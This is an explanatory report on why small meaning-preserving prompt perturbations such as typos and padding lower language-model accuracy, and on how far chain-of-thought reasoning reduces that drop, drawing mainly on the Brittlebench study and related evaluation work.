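# Whether corrupted reasoning explains accuracy drops under input perturbations, and when reasoning protects against them

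## What the claim says and what would count against it

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt. A few typos, extra spaces or stray quotation marks in the prompt can turn a right answer into a wrong one, although a person would read the question the same way. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models for this weakness. It proposes that small changes to a prompt can damage the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and that reasoning helps only as long as it escapes that damage.

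A model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens. It interprets each token using attention, a mechanism that draws in information from earlier tokens and gives some of them more weight than others. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare or misspelt word tends to break into several, so a typo changes the tokens the model works with. Romanou and colleagues note that a model may tokenize two versions of a question completely differently even when a person sees no significant difference between them.

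Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its steps before it answers. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a problem that asks how many blue golf balls a juggler has if half of his 16 balls are golf balls and half of those are blue. A model that answers directly outputs only 4. With chain-of-thought prompting, it first writes that 16 / 2 = 8 balls are golf balls and that 8 / 2 = 4 of these are blue. This intermediate text is called the reasoning trace. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, writes a trace without being asked because its developers trained it to, and many reasoning models have a setting for how much reasoning they do.

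A perturbation is a deliberate change to the prompt. It is meaning-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and keeps everything needed to find it. Brittleness is a model's tendency to switch between right and wrong answers under meaning-preserving perturbations.

### How large the problem is

Romanou and colleagues perturbed the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in about fifteen ways and compared each model's accuracy on clean and perturbed prompts. The benchmarks include MMLU, which covers a wide range of school and university subjects, and GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. The accuracy drop is the difference between the two accuracies, in percentage points. Their headline figure, a drop of about 21 points, comes from the weakest model in the set, Llama 3.1 8B, and one contrived perturbation, which puts five quotation marks before the prompt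 and five after it. The model's accuracy averaged over the six benchmarks fell by about half, from 43.48% to 21.87%.

Other models lost less accuracy, and their losses came from different kinds of perturbation. The table shows how much accuracy five of the eight models lost under the most harmful perturbation of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks. Padding means characters added before and after the prompt, and added context means extras such as a persona or an emotional appeal.

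| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Word-level changes lower every model's accuracy, including that of the two commercial models. Padding mostly affects the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Paraphrasing changes far more of the text than a typo does, but it barely affects most models' accuracy. The 21-point drop is also not the largest, since quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 27.34 points when the prompt included a few solved examples.

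Because the damage is so uneven, it can change how models rank against each other. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after a perturbation, and a single perturbation changed the order in 63% of cases. Added newlines changed the order the most. The rank correlation between the clean and perturbed orders, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.63 for newlines and 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation.

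An accuracy drop is an average, and it can hide a good deal of movement in both directions. The same authors therefore define a brittleness score that looks at single questions. Let *Y* be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it does not. The variance of *Y* over all questions and all versions of them splits into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = (variance between questions) + (average variance between versions of the same question)

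The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. A model that always gets the same half of the questions right, however they are worded, has an accuracy of 50% and a brittleness of zero. A model that correctly answers half the versions of every question also has an accuracy of 50%, but its brittleness is 100%. Most of the open-weight models scored roughly 50% on brittleness, and the commercial ones above 25%. These scores are upper bounds because each version was run only once, and a model may also change its answer by chance.

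We can't tell from these figures what part the written reasoning played. The instruction for the multiple-choice questions let the models reason at any length before answering, and GPT-5 ran with its internal reasoning set to the minimum. Any explanation has to account for the drops, but they do not favour one explanation over another.

### Where the claim comes from

In an appendix on chain-of-thought prompting, Romanou and colleagues ask whether and when reasoning reduces brittleness. They found that it helped Claude Opus 4.5 a little, and that perturbed prompts went together with worse traces. They conclude that reasoning can soften the effect of a perturbation "primarily when it is not itself compromised by the perturbation". In the body of the paper they put this more strictly, saying that reasoning can mitigate brittleness "only when the reasoning process itself remains intact". A model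 that regularly reached the right answer through a damaged trace, where it would have failed without reasoning, would refute the stricter version, while "primarily" leaves room for exceptions.

Both questions start from findings about people. The first finding is that explaining helps people discover general principles. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (Williams and Lombrozo, 2010), 150 participants saw pictures of eight alien robots of two types. Body shape, an obvious feature, sorted six of the eight correctly. A subtler rule about the feet, pointed for one type and flat for the other, sorted all eight. Half of the participants explained why each robot might belong to its type, and the other half described each robot. Of the 75 who explained, 26 found the rule about the feet, compared with 6 of the 75 who described. The hope is that written reasoning will likewise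 steer language models from a brittle shortcut to the principle behind the question.

Some of the same psychologists later found a limit to the human result. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder had people learn to sort ten vehicles into two categories. When the obvious pattern had two exceptions, 52% of those who explained never learned to sort all ten correctly, compared with 25% of those who only thought aloud. Explaining pushes people towards broad patterns, whether or not those patterns hold. So even in people, where the case for reasoning is strongest, undisturbed reasoning can make performance worse.

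The second finding comes from *Various sources of distraction during analogical reasoning* (Kucwaj, Ociepka and Chuderski, 2022), in which 210 young adults solved picture analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" For example, a puddle is to a rain boot as a hot pot is to an oven mitt. The eight options included semantic lures, such as a gas burner, which is related to a hot pot, and perceptual lures, such as a basket, which looks like one. People chose wrongly in about 10% of trials. Semantic lures related to the third picture made up half of the errors, and perceptual lures had little effect. Romanou and colleagues infer from this that reasoning helps when distraction does not compromise it.

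This experiment cannot show that reasoning stops helping once a distraction reaches it, because it counted which wrong options people picked and had no group that answered without reasoning. The paper also suggests a different order of events, in which people chose a lure mainly because they had already failed to grasp the relation. General reasoning ability accounted for much of the difference in who resisted the lures. The parallel with prompts is awkward too, because a typo or a row of quotation marks is surely closer to the basket than to the gas burner, yet surface changes of this kind did the most harm in *Brittlebench*. The psychology is a good reason to ask the question about language models, but answering it requires experiments on the models themselves.

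### Three routes to a wrong answer

Misspelling one word in the earlier juggler problem gives "Half of the balls are golf balls, and hlaf of the golf balls are blue." The correct answer is still 4. If a model that solved the clean version now answers 8, it could have reached that answer in at least three ways.

The model may have gone wrong in the trace. In that case, it writes that 8 of the balls are golf balls and that the golf balls are blue, which omits the second halving, and then takes its answer from what it has written. This is the trace route, and the claim depends on it. *Correlation or Causation* (2025), a paper on the causal structure of model reasoning, describes this structure as a causal chain in which the instruction leads to the written reasoning, which leads to the answer. The typo introduces an error into the written reasoning, and the answer inherits it.

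Or the trace may be fine. The model writes 16 / 2 = 8 and 8 / 2 = 4, and then gives 8 as its final answer. In a person this would be bizarre. In a language model it is possible because the misspelt prompt is still there, in front of the trace, when the model produces the answer. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) sets out the probabilities. With *Q* for the question and its instructions, *C* for the trace and *A* for the answer, they come to

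p(*A*, *C* | *Q*) = p(*C* | *Q*) × p(*A* | *C*, *Q*)

Both factors depend on the question. A typo can make a good trace less likely (the first factor), and it can also make the right answer less likely given the trace (the second factor). The second effect is the bypass route.

A large drop in accuracy need not involve any failure of reasoning. When Romanou and colleagues moved from multiple-choice questions to HumanEval, a benchmark on which models write short programs, word-level perturbations cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.20% to 0.92%. They attributed the drop to copying. Where the perturbation had split words in the prompt, the model reproduced the splits in its code, as in `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which does not run even if the logic behind it is sound.

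The last possibility, the shared-damage route, is the hardest to spot. Before it writes anything, the model turns the prompt into an internal reading, the numbers that attention and the rest of the network compute from the tokens. If "hlaf" garbles that reading, the model may be set to answer 8 from the start. It then writes a trace that leaves out the second halving and answers 8, but the answer does not depend on the trace, because both come from the same garbled reading. *Correlation or Causation* describes a similar structure, which it calls common cause, where the trace is a post-hoc explanation of something the model already, in effect, believes.

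Shared damage and the trace route both produce a faulty trace followed by a wrong answer, so collecting more examples will not distinguish them. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) describes the general problem, that an unseen third factor can make two things look like cause and effect, and the standard remedy, which is to manipulate the supposed cause and observe what happens.

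Here that means leaving the corrupted word "hlaf" in the prompt, replacing the faulty trace with a correct one, and letting the model answer.

- If the harm came by the trace route, the answer should return to 4.
- If it came by the bypass route, a correct trace makes no difference. The model had one already and answered 8 regardless.
- If it came by shared damage, the answer should again stay wrong, since the garbled reading is still in place. Repairing that reading inside the model should mend the trace and the answer together.

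Real models will probably show a mixture of indirect effects, which pass through the trace, and direct effects, which bypass it. If a perturbation lowers accuracy by 10 points and correct traces restore 6, then about 6 points look like an indirect effect and the other 4 like a direct effect. However, if a repaired trace ends in "8 / 2 = 4", a model that misread the problem might simply copy the answer. A failure to recover is therefore stronger evidence against the claim than a recovery is for it.

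### Two questions that need separate answers

The claim has two parts. The first is that damage to the reasoning trace explains the accuracy drop, and testing it requires comparing different traces under the same perturbed prompt. The second is that intact reasoning protects against the drop, meaning that the drop is smaller than it would be without reasoning. Testing this requires comparing the same model with and without reasoning, on both clean and perturbed prompts. Higher overall accuracy is not enough to show protection, because if reasoning adds five points on clean and perturbed prompts alike, the drop stays the same.

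The two questions can have different answers. A model's typo-induced errors might all follow from misreadings in its trace, while the model loses just as many points when it answers directly. Trace damage then explains the drop in the runs with reasoning, but reasoning protects nothing. Another model could halve its drop by restating the question without the typos at the top of its trace, while its remaining errors all come by the bypass route. In that case reasoning does protect the model, even though trace damage explains none of the remaining drop.

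Claude Opus 4.5 lost accuracy under perturbation even when Romanou and colleagues did not prompt it for a chain of thought, so damage to prompted reasoning cannot fully explain its brittleness. Trace damage might still explain the drop that remains when a model does reason, but that explanation would fail if the answers stayed wrong even with correct traces. The claim that reasoning protects accuracy would fail if coherent, complete traces came with drops as large as those of direct answers. It is not safe to assume that reasoning helps, because Wang and colleagues, reviewing work up to June 2025, found that reasoning techniques hold promise for robustness but that reasoning models are often as vulnerable as other models, or more so.

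## Choosing perturbations that leave the question answerable

Both comparisons use a set of perturbed prompts, and both give misleading results if some of those prompts no longer contain the information needed to answer them. If a perturbation deletes the number of balls from the juggler problem, neither a model nor a person can recover it by reasoning. The resulting drop in accuracy is not brittleness, and it would make reasoning look useless as protection. An evaluator therefore has to choose and check the perturbations before measuring anything.

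Some benchmarks deliberately change the problem itself. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) contains 279 hard mathematics problems edited so that the original solution steps no longer apply. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by 16.49% on them. This benchmark tests whether a model notices that a familiar method has stopped working, which is a different weakness from sensitivity to perturbations that leave the problem unchanged.

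### The four groups in Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues sort their perturbations into four groups by the part of the prompt that changes. The table shows them applied to the sentence "Half of the balls are golf balls." and gives the settings used for the main results. Stopwords are common words such as "of" and "the", and ␣ marks an added space.

| Group | Perturbation | Example | Default setting |
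|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos | Hlaf of the blals are golf balls. | 50% chance per word and 50% per character |
| Word-level | Split words | Ha lf of the balls are go lf balls. | 30% chance per word |
| Word-level | Merged words | Half ofthe balls are golfballs. | 30% chance per word |
| Word-level | Runs of spaces | Half of the ba␣␣␣lls are golf balls. | 10% chance after each character, 1 to 10 spaces |
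| Word-level | Deleted stopwords | Half balls golf balls. | Nothing to set |
| Word-level | Spaces around punctuation | Half of the balls are golf balls␣. | Nothing to set |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or newlines | """""Half of the balls are golf balls.""""" | 5 characters at each end |
| Added context | Persona, emotional appeal or explanatory paraphrase | You are a maths teacher. Half of the balls are golf balls. | Nothing to set |
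| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new syntax or free rewording | Golf balls make up half of the balls. | One rewrite by GPT-4o |

Some of these settings are harsh, since few people type so badly that each word has a 50% chance of a typo. To limit the damage, typos are not allowed in equations or other mathematical expressions, where changing a single character can change the calculation.

### Checking that the meaning survives

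Romanou and colleagues checked the four changes most likely to destroy information: typos, deleted stopwords, merged words and split words. They sampled 100 questions for each change on each of six benchmarks, 2,400 in all. GPT-5 compared each original question with its perturbed version and judged whether the change had removed or altered something the answer depends on. It found that this had happened in five samples, so about 99.8% passed.

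The failures came from two of the benchmarks and two kinds of change, and they involved words or symbols essential to a question's logic. For example, splitting "greater than" can break a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can make it unclear how two quantities relate. Damage to mathematical notation and scientific constants had the same effect.

Three expert annotators also made this judgement on 35 questions per combination, or 840 pairs. Their raw agreement with each other was 89.2%. Corrected for chance, it was 0.714 by Cohen's kappa and 0.833 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with GPT-5 in 94.0% of cases.

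These figures suggest that 99.8% is too optimistic. GPT-5 flagged only five pairs, so if it rated the same pairs as the annotators, nearly all of the 6% disagreement must come from pairs where the annotators found lost information and GPT-5 did not. The annotators may be wrong about some of these pairs, but 6% is still not negligible when typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 4.28 points.

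Comparing the two versions also makes the perturbed one seem clearer than it is, because anyone who has just read the original knows what a mangled word should be. A stricter check would show people only the perturbed question and see whether they reach the expected answer.

Human annotators gave the paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5 in about 98% of their ratings. For all the other perturbations, Romanou and colleagues also compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The average similarity between original and perturbed versions was 0.962, where 1 means identical. But a measure of overall similarity is unlikely to detect one changed digit, which may be enough to change the answer to an arithmetic problem.

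### When a typo lands on a number

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested models on GSM8K, a benchmark of multi-step maths word problems. They introduced typos either by replacing a character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard (keyboard noise) or by reversing two adjacent characters (character swap). They chose the words to corrupt uniformly at random and stated no exception for numbers, and their results confirm that some typos altered numbers.

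One analysis of which typos did the harm used 237 cases in which one of four open-weight models had solved the clean problem and was then given a version with character swaps in 10% of the words. The answer became wrong in 77% of cases where a swap hit a number, compared with 33% where none did. In a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while the others stay fixed, hitting a number was a strong predictor of a wrong answer (p = 8.4 × 10⁻⁸). The share of corrupted tokens (p = 0.45) and the amount of attention they drew (p = 0.65) had no detectable effect.

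Zhu and colleagues explain this by how easily a reader could recover what the typo changed. A reader can often infer a misspelt word from the words around it, whereas a quantity usually appears only once and can't be inferred from the rest of the problem. A spellchecker can't help, because "a corrupted numeral remains a valid numeral".

That last point undermines the scoring as well. Suppose the juggler has 48 balls instead of 16. Half are golf balls and half of those are blue, so the answer is 12. A typo then changes 48 to 84 in the prompt. A model that reads the prompt carefully computes 84 / 2 = 42 and 42 / 2 = 21, and answers 21. This is correct for the altered question, but the scorer marks it wrong because the answer key still lists 12. The better a model reasons, the more consistently it will give the answer that is marked wrong.

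A case like this would also confuse the test of cause and effect, because the model made no mistake but its answer counts as wrong. Since the trace is flawless, the supposed error appears to have taken the bypass route. If an experimenter then substitutes the trace from the clean prompt, which ends in 12, the model will probably answer 12, and the error will appear to have taken the trace route instead.

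A typo that changes a number does not preserve meaning in the sense needed here, because a reader who sees only 84 cannot know that the writer meant 48. Zhu and colleagues describe their typos as preserving the intended meaning, but in this case only the writer's intention is unchanged.

Reported drops on arithmetic therefore probably overstate brittleness when typos can change the digits. Swapping characters in 10% of the words lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.5% to 56.9%, and an unknown part of that 27.6-point drop comes from swaps that changed the problem itself. Changed problems are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because a third of the answers in the regression sample turned wrong even when no number was damaged. If swaps damaged a number in 20 of every 100 problems, about 15 of those 20 answers would turn wrong, along with about 26 of the other 80. Excluding the 20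 problems with damaged numbers would lower the failure rate from about 42% to 33%.

In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues took problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and put typos either in the text needed for the solution or in an irrelevant stretch of the same length. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the typos were in the needed text and by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant text, so the location of the typos clearly matters a great deal. Unless the typos avoided the numbers, though, part of the 21-point drop may again come from problems that the typos changed.

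The GSM8K results in *Brittlebench* need similar caution. Word-level changes lowered Qwen3 32B's score there by 14.88 points. It is unclear whether the rule on typos treats a bare "48" in a sentence as a mathematical expression, and the check on meaning appears to have covered only the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

The simplest remedy is to protect every digit from typos. An evaluator who wants to perturb the numbers can change their format but keep their value, for instance by writing "forty-eight" for "48". Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, paired 677 GSM8K problems with versions that changed names or number formats. They still found three small open-weight models fragile, so altered quantities don't fully explain brittleness on arithmetic.

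### Separating brittleness from chance

Chance can inflate the brittleness score even when the perturbations are sound. In this small example, a model answers four versions of each of four questions, and 1 means a correct answer.

| Question | Clean | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Share correct | Variance within the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
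| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The model gets 9 of the 16 cells right, so the total variance is 9/16 × 7/16 = 0.246. The average of the last column, 0.109, is the part due to prompt sensitivity. The other 0.137 is the variance in the share correct across questions, which reflects how hard each question is for this model. The brittleness score is 0.109 / 0.246, or 44%.

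Harsher typos would raise the score, so Romanou and colleagues caution that scores are comparable only between models tested on the same set of perturbations. The score also doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another, so Question 4 is rated perfectly stable even if the model gave four different wrong answers.

Each cell in the table comes from a single run. Language models usually pick each token at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Wang (2025) calls this prediction noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. The model may have an even chance of answering question 3 correctly however it is worded, in which case the differences in the row 1, 0, 0, 1 are due to chance.

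Running each version several times separates the two explanations. In an appendix, Romanou and colleagues give the formula for this, which has three parts:

Var(*Y*) = (variance between questions) + (average variance between versions, using each version's average over its runs) + (average variance between runs of the same version)

With only one run per version, the last two parts can't be separated, and noise is counted as brittleness. Suppose the model answers each version of question 3 ten times. If it is right 10, 0, 0 and 10 times, all the variation is between versions, so the whole 0.25 is prompt sensitivity. If it is right 5 times on every version, the whole 0.25 is noise. In practice, noise would also make the counts differ slightly, perhaps 6, 4, 5 and 5, because an average over ten such runs still has a variance of 0.25 / 10 = 0.025. A careful estimate of prompt sensitivity subtracts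 this variance.

Turning the randomness off would require fewer runs, but it can make a trivial edit look important. A setting called temperature controls how often a model departs from its most likely next token, and at zero it almost never does. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 this way, and their two-part score assumes that the remaining noise is negligible. But Wang regards a low temperature or a fixed random seed as a brittle fix that works only for exactly the same model, and a changed prompt raises a similar problem. If two answers are almost equally likely, a model at zero temperature keeps giving one of them until some trivial edit switches it to the other. In a single run, that switch looks like the effect of a particular typo, while repeated runs at a normal temperature would show that the two answers were almost equally likely.

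Chance distorts the accuracy drop less, because lucky and unlucky runs tend to cancel out over many questions, but it still limits how small a drop an experiment can detect. Wang calculates that on HumanEval's 164 questions, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, if each model answers each question once and the analysis ignores that both answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated runs lowers this threshold to 2 to 4 points. The same calculation applies when comparing one model's accuracy on clean and perturbed prompts.

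Two common ways of reporting results also make noise look like damage from the perturbation. One is to count only the questions a model got right on the clean prompt. Some of those answers were lucky and would be wrong on a rerun even without a perturbation. Rerunning the clean prompts shows how many. The other is to report the worst result in a group of perturbations, as *Brittlebench* does. The largest of several noisy drops tends to be an overestimate, and this bias tends to be greater for the word-level figure, which is the worst of six perturbations, than for the padding figure, which is the worst of three.

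### What to record

"Typos" is too vague a description of a perturbation. The record should state which characters the typos could change, especially whether they could alter digits, negations or comparisons.

A study should also report how severe its perturbations are. Zhu and colleagues corrupted 10% of the words for their main results, while *Brittlebench* gave every word a 50% chance of being corrupted. On GSM8K, the four models in Zhu and colleagues' study averaged 54.9% accuracy with character swaps in 5% of the words and 11.2% with swaps in 30%. If a study combines perturbations, it should also record their order. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of perturbations to Qwen3 8B on MMLU and found that some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45 points and that reversing the order could change the result.

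Most perturbations change the number of tokens in the prompt, so an experiment should include a length-matched control, such as the neutral padding that Zhu and colleagues used to separate the effect of length from that of misspelling.

Researchers should record what varied between repeated runs. Zhu and colleagues repeated their main experiments with three random seeds and found standard deviations typically below one point. The seeds changed the sample of questions and the placement of the typos, but the model always output its most likely next token. The small deviations therefore don't show how often the model would change its answer to the same prompt at a normal temperature.

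## Measuring whether reasoning reduces the accuracy drop

If the perturbations leave every question answerable, an evaluator can test whether reasoning protects a model from them. The model answers the clean and perturbed versions of each question, both with and without reasoning.

The conditions should differ only in whether the prompt contains typos and whether the model reasons before answering. Both perturbed conditions need the same typos in the same places. The typos should be in the question and not in the instruction to reason, since typos in the instruction may cause the model to skip the reasoning. All the questions should stay in the analysis. Keeping only those that the model answered correctly on the clean prompt without reasoning inflates the drop for direct answers, so reasoning will seem to protect accuracy even if it does nothing.

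The scoring method should also be the same throughout. For direct answers to multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can use the probability that the model assigns to the correct letter. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this where possible because it removes sampling noise. But it doesn't work when the answer depends on a sampled reasoning trace. Scoring direct answers by probability and reasoned answers by their text would mix the effect of the scoring method with the effect of reasoning.

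### From four accuracies to one number

Protection is the difference between the two accuracy drops:

protection = (drop without reasoning) − (drop with reasoning)

The value is positive when reasoning makes the drop smaller and negative when it makes the drop larger. The same subtraction works for a single question. In this invented example, 1 means the answer was correct.

| Question | Direct, clean | Direct, perturbed | Reasoning, clean | Reasoning, perturbed | Protection |
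|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Average | 60% | 20% | 100% | 80% | 20 points |

Accuracy falls by 40 points without reasoning and by 20 points with it, so protection is 20 points, which is also the average of the last column. On question 3, reasoning corrects two wrong answers but provides no protection because there was no drop to reduce. On question 2, reasoning does no harm but still lowers measured protection because it helps only on the clean prompt.

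A regression can estimate the same quantity. Let *R* be 1 for answers with reasoning and 0 for answers without, and let *P* be 1 for perturbed prompts and 0 for clean ones. The model is

accuracy = *a* + *b* × *R* + *c* × *P* + *d* × *R* × *P*

Here *a* is the clean accuracy without reasoning, *b* is what reasoning adds on clean prompts, and *c* is the change that the perturbation causes without reasoning. The interaction term, *d*, applies only when *R* and *P* are both 1, and it equals protection. In the example, *a* = 60, *b* = 40, *c* = −40 and *d* = 20, which add up to the 80% in the last condition. A regression can also allow for differences between benchmarks and give a standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to have moved the estimate.

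### Claude Opus 4.5 with and without chain-of-thought prompting

Romanou and colleagues ran this experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 with their six multiple-choice benchmarks. They used three of the most harmful word-level perturbations: typos, deleted stopwords and runs of extra spaces.

The first comparison, between answers with and without chain-of-thought prompting, covered 83,870 paired questions, presumably including several versions of the same question. Claude answered 3,413 (4.1%) correctly only with chain-of-thought prompting and 1,454 (1.7%) correctly only without it. This split was significantly uneven by McNemar's test (χ² = 787.71, p < 0.001), so chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy. The comparison can't show whether it protects against perturbations, because clean and perturbed prompts are pooled.

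The four accuracies do separate them.

| | Clean | Perturbed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain-of-thought prompting | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 |
| With chain-of-thought prompting | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 |
| Difference | 1.02 | 1.43 | 0.41 |

Chain-of-thought prompting reduces Claude's accuracy drop under perturbation by 0.41 percentage points, from 2.79 to 2.38, or from about 28 correct answers lost per 1,000 prompts to about 24. That is a 15% reduction. Romanou and colleagues report 17%, which fits only if the 0.41 points are divided by the smaller drop, 2.38. They describe the effect as quite small, and most of the drop remains.

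### The same result on three scales

Two accuracy drops can be compared by subtracting accuracies, comparing error rates, or comparing odds. Claude's error rate rose from 8.00% to 10.79% without chain-of-thought prompting, and from 6.98% to 9.36% with it. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so an accuracy of 92% has odds of 92 / 8 = 11.5. Dividing the odds on perturbed prompts by the odds on clean prompts gives an odds ratio, which is 1 if the perturbation has no effect and falls towards 0 as the damage grows.

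| Scale | Without chain-of-thought prompting | With chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Points of accuracy lost | 2.79 | 2.38 |
| Errors, perturbed / clean | 10.79 / 8.00 = 1.35 | 9.36 / 6.98 = 1.34 |
| Odds of a right answer, perturbed / clean | 8.27 / 11.50 = 0.72 | 9.68 / 13.33 = 0.73 |

The protection almost disappears when measured by the relative increase in errors or by the odds ratio. The perturbations raised errors by about 35% in one case and 34% in the other, and the odds ratios differ by about 0.01.

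The accuracy drop is smaller with reasoning mostly because Claude makes fewer errors to begin with. A 35% increase in errors lowers accuracy by 2.79 points when the initial error rate is 8.00%, as it is without reasoning, and by 2.43 points when it is 6.98%, as it is with reasoning. This accounts for 0.36 points of the 0.41-point difference between the drops, leaving only about 0.05 points for any further protection. On this reading, chain-of-thought prompting made Claude slightly more accurate in general, and typos increased its errors by about the same proportion with or without it.

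The direction of an effect can differ across the three scales. Suppose a perturbation lowers a model's accuracy from 60% to 40% without reasoning and from 90% to 75% with it. The drop is 5 points smaller with reasoning, but the error rate grows by a factor of 2.5 (from 10% to 25%), compared with 1.5 without reasoning (from 40% to 60%).

The same problem arises in medical trials that test two treatments at once. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, define the interaction on each of the three scales and point out that having no interaction on one scale implies having one on another. In observational research too, according to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will always vary with the other on at least one scale. So when reasoning and typos both affect accuracy,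 an evaluator who tries enough scales will find that reasoning either reduces the effect of typos or increases it.

The choice should depend on the practical question. Points are the right unit for measuring the harm typos do in a product, because they translate directly into numbers of wrong answers. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* likewise describes the additive scale as more suitable for deciding where to direct treatments, although guidelines in that field suggest also reporting the multiplicative scale.

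For users who make many typos, the decision to switch reasoning on depends on the total accuracy gain on perturbed prompts rather than on protection. That gain is 1.43 points, or about 14 more correct answers per 1,000, and has to be weighed against the cost of the longer output. In research on image classifiers, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) calls this gain relative robustness.

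The same paper defines effective robustness as accuracy under changed conditions beyond what a system's ordinary accuracy would predict. This measure comes closest to capturing the claim that reasoning protects specifically against perturbations. The prediction comes from a trend fitted to many baseline systems. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) reports that this trend is linear on many image datasets when both accuracies are converted to log-odds, which is a reason to use log-odds when comparing models of very different accuracy.

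No such trend exists for Claude with these perturbations, but a crude substitute is to assume that the perturbations multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, 0.72, with or without reasoning. Claude's accuracy on perturbed prompts with chain-of-thought prompting would then be 90.55%. It was actually 90.64%, so its effective robustness is about 0.09 percentage points.

A relative loss can also be measured against either the right answers or the wrong ones, so the term needs care in reports of protection. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026), a study of code-writing models, compares the relative degradation of runs with and without chain-of-thought prompting. If that means the share of correct answers lost, Claude's losses would be 3.0% without chain-of-thought prompting and 2.6% with it. The protection looks much as it does in percentage points, because dividing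 by an accuracy close to 100% changes little, but it nearly disappears when the losses are measured relative to errors.

### Figures that do not agree

The paired counts and the accuracies in *Brittlebench* can't describe the same set of answers. The counts imply that chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by (3,413 − 1,454) / 83,870, or 2.34 points. The four accuracies show gains of 1.02 points on clean prompts and 1.43 on perturbed ones, so the overall gain should lie between those two figures. A misprint in the counts is unlikely, since they reproduce the McNemar statistic exactly. Perhaps the accuracies weight each benchmark equally while the counts pool all the questions, or the two analyses used different runs.

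The regression doesn't match the averages either. Romanou and colleagues report its interaction term as 0.007 in the text (p = 0.006) and 0.008 in a table (p = 0.005). Because accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 1, these equal 0.7 and 0.8 percentage points, nearly twice the 0.41 from the averages. If every question had contributed one answer to each condition and the averages had pooled all the answers, the regression would also have given 0.41. The regression used 247,612 answers, enough for 123,806 pairs, so it evidently covered more data than the McNemar test, which used 83,870 pairs.

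Claude's clean accuracy without chain-of-thought prompting also varies: it is 92.00% in this experiment but 78.64% in the main results, where typos alone lowered it by 4.28 points. The paper's text lists MathQA, a set of maths word problems, among the benchmarks where chain-of-thought prompting brought no improvement, but a figure caption lists it among those where accuracy clearly improved. The text also describes the 1.7% and 4% from the paired comparison as error rates, although they are the shares of questions that Claude got right in only one of the two conditions.

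All the estimates of protection are positive, but the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of two. Even under the largest estimate, most of the drop remains, since the coefficients in the regression table imply a drop of 3.9 points without chain-of-thought prompting and 3.1 points with it.

### Unreadable answers

A program extracted Claude's final answers by searching its output for a fixed pattern. When extraction failed for a question, Romanou and colleagues excluded that question from both sides of the comparison. This keeps the pairs intact, but it can hide failures the experiment should detect, such as a perturbed prompt leading Claude to write a rambling trace that never settles on a letter.

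Very few such cases would be enough to change the result. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 perturbed questions ended in a trace without a readable answer, and that Claude was right on 90.64% of the other 9,950. Counting the 50 as wrong lowers its accuracy to 90.19% and raises the drop with chain-of-thought prompting to 2.83 points. If the direct answers to those 50 questions were about as accurate as the rest, and extraction rarely failed on clean prompts, the drop without chain-of-thought prompting stays at 2.79 points, so chain-of-thought prompting no longer reduces the drop.

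Excluding unreadable answers could also make reasoning look less protective than it was, if the program often failed to read direct answers to perturbed prompts. An evaluator should therefore report the number of unreadable answers in each of the four conditions and calculate protection twice, once without them and once counting them as wrong. The second figure is the relevant one for a product that passes answers to other software, because an answer the software can't read is useless.

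### Ceilings and floors

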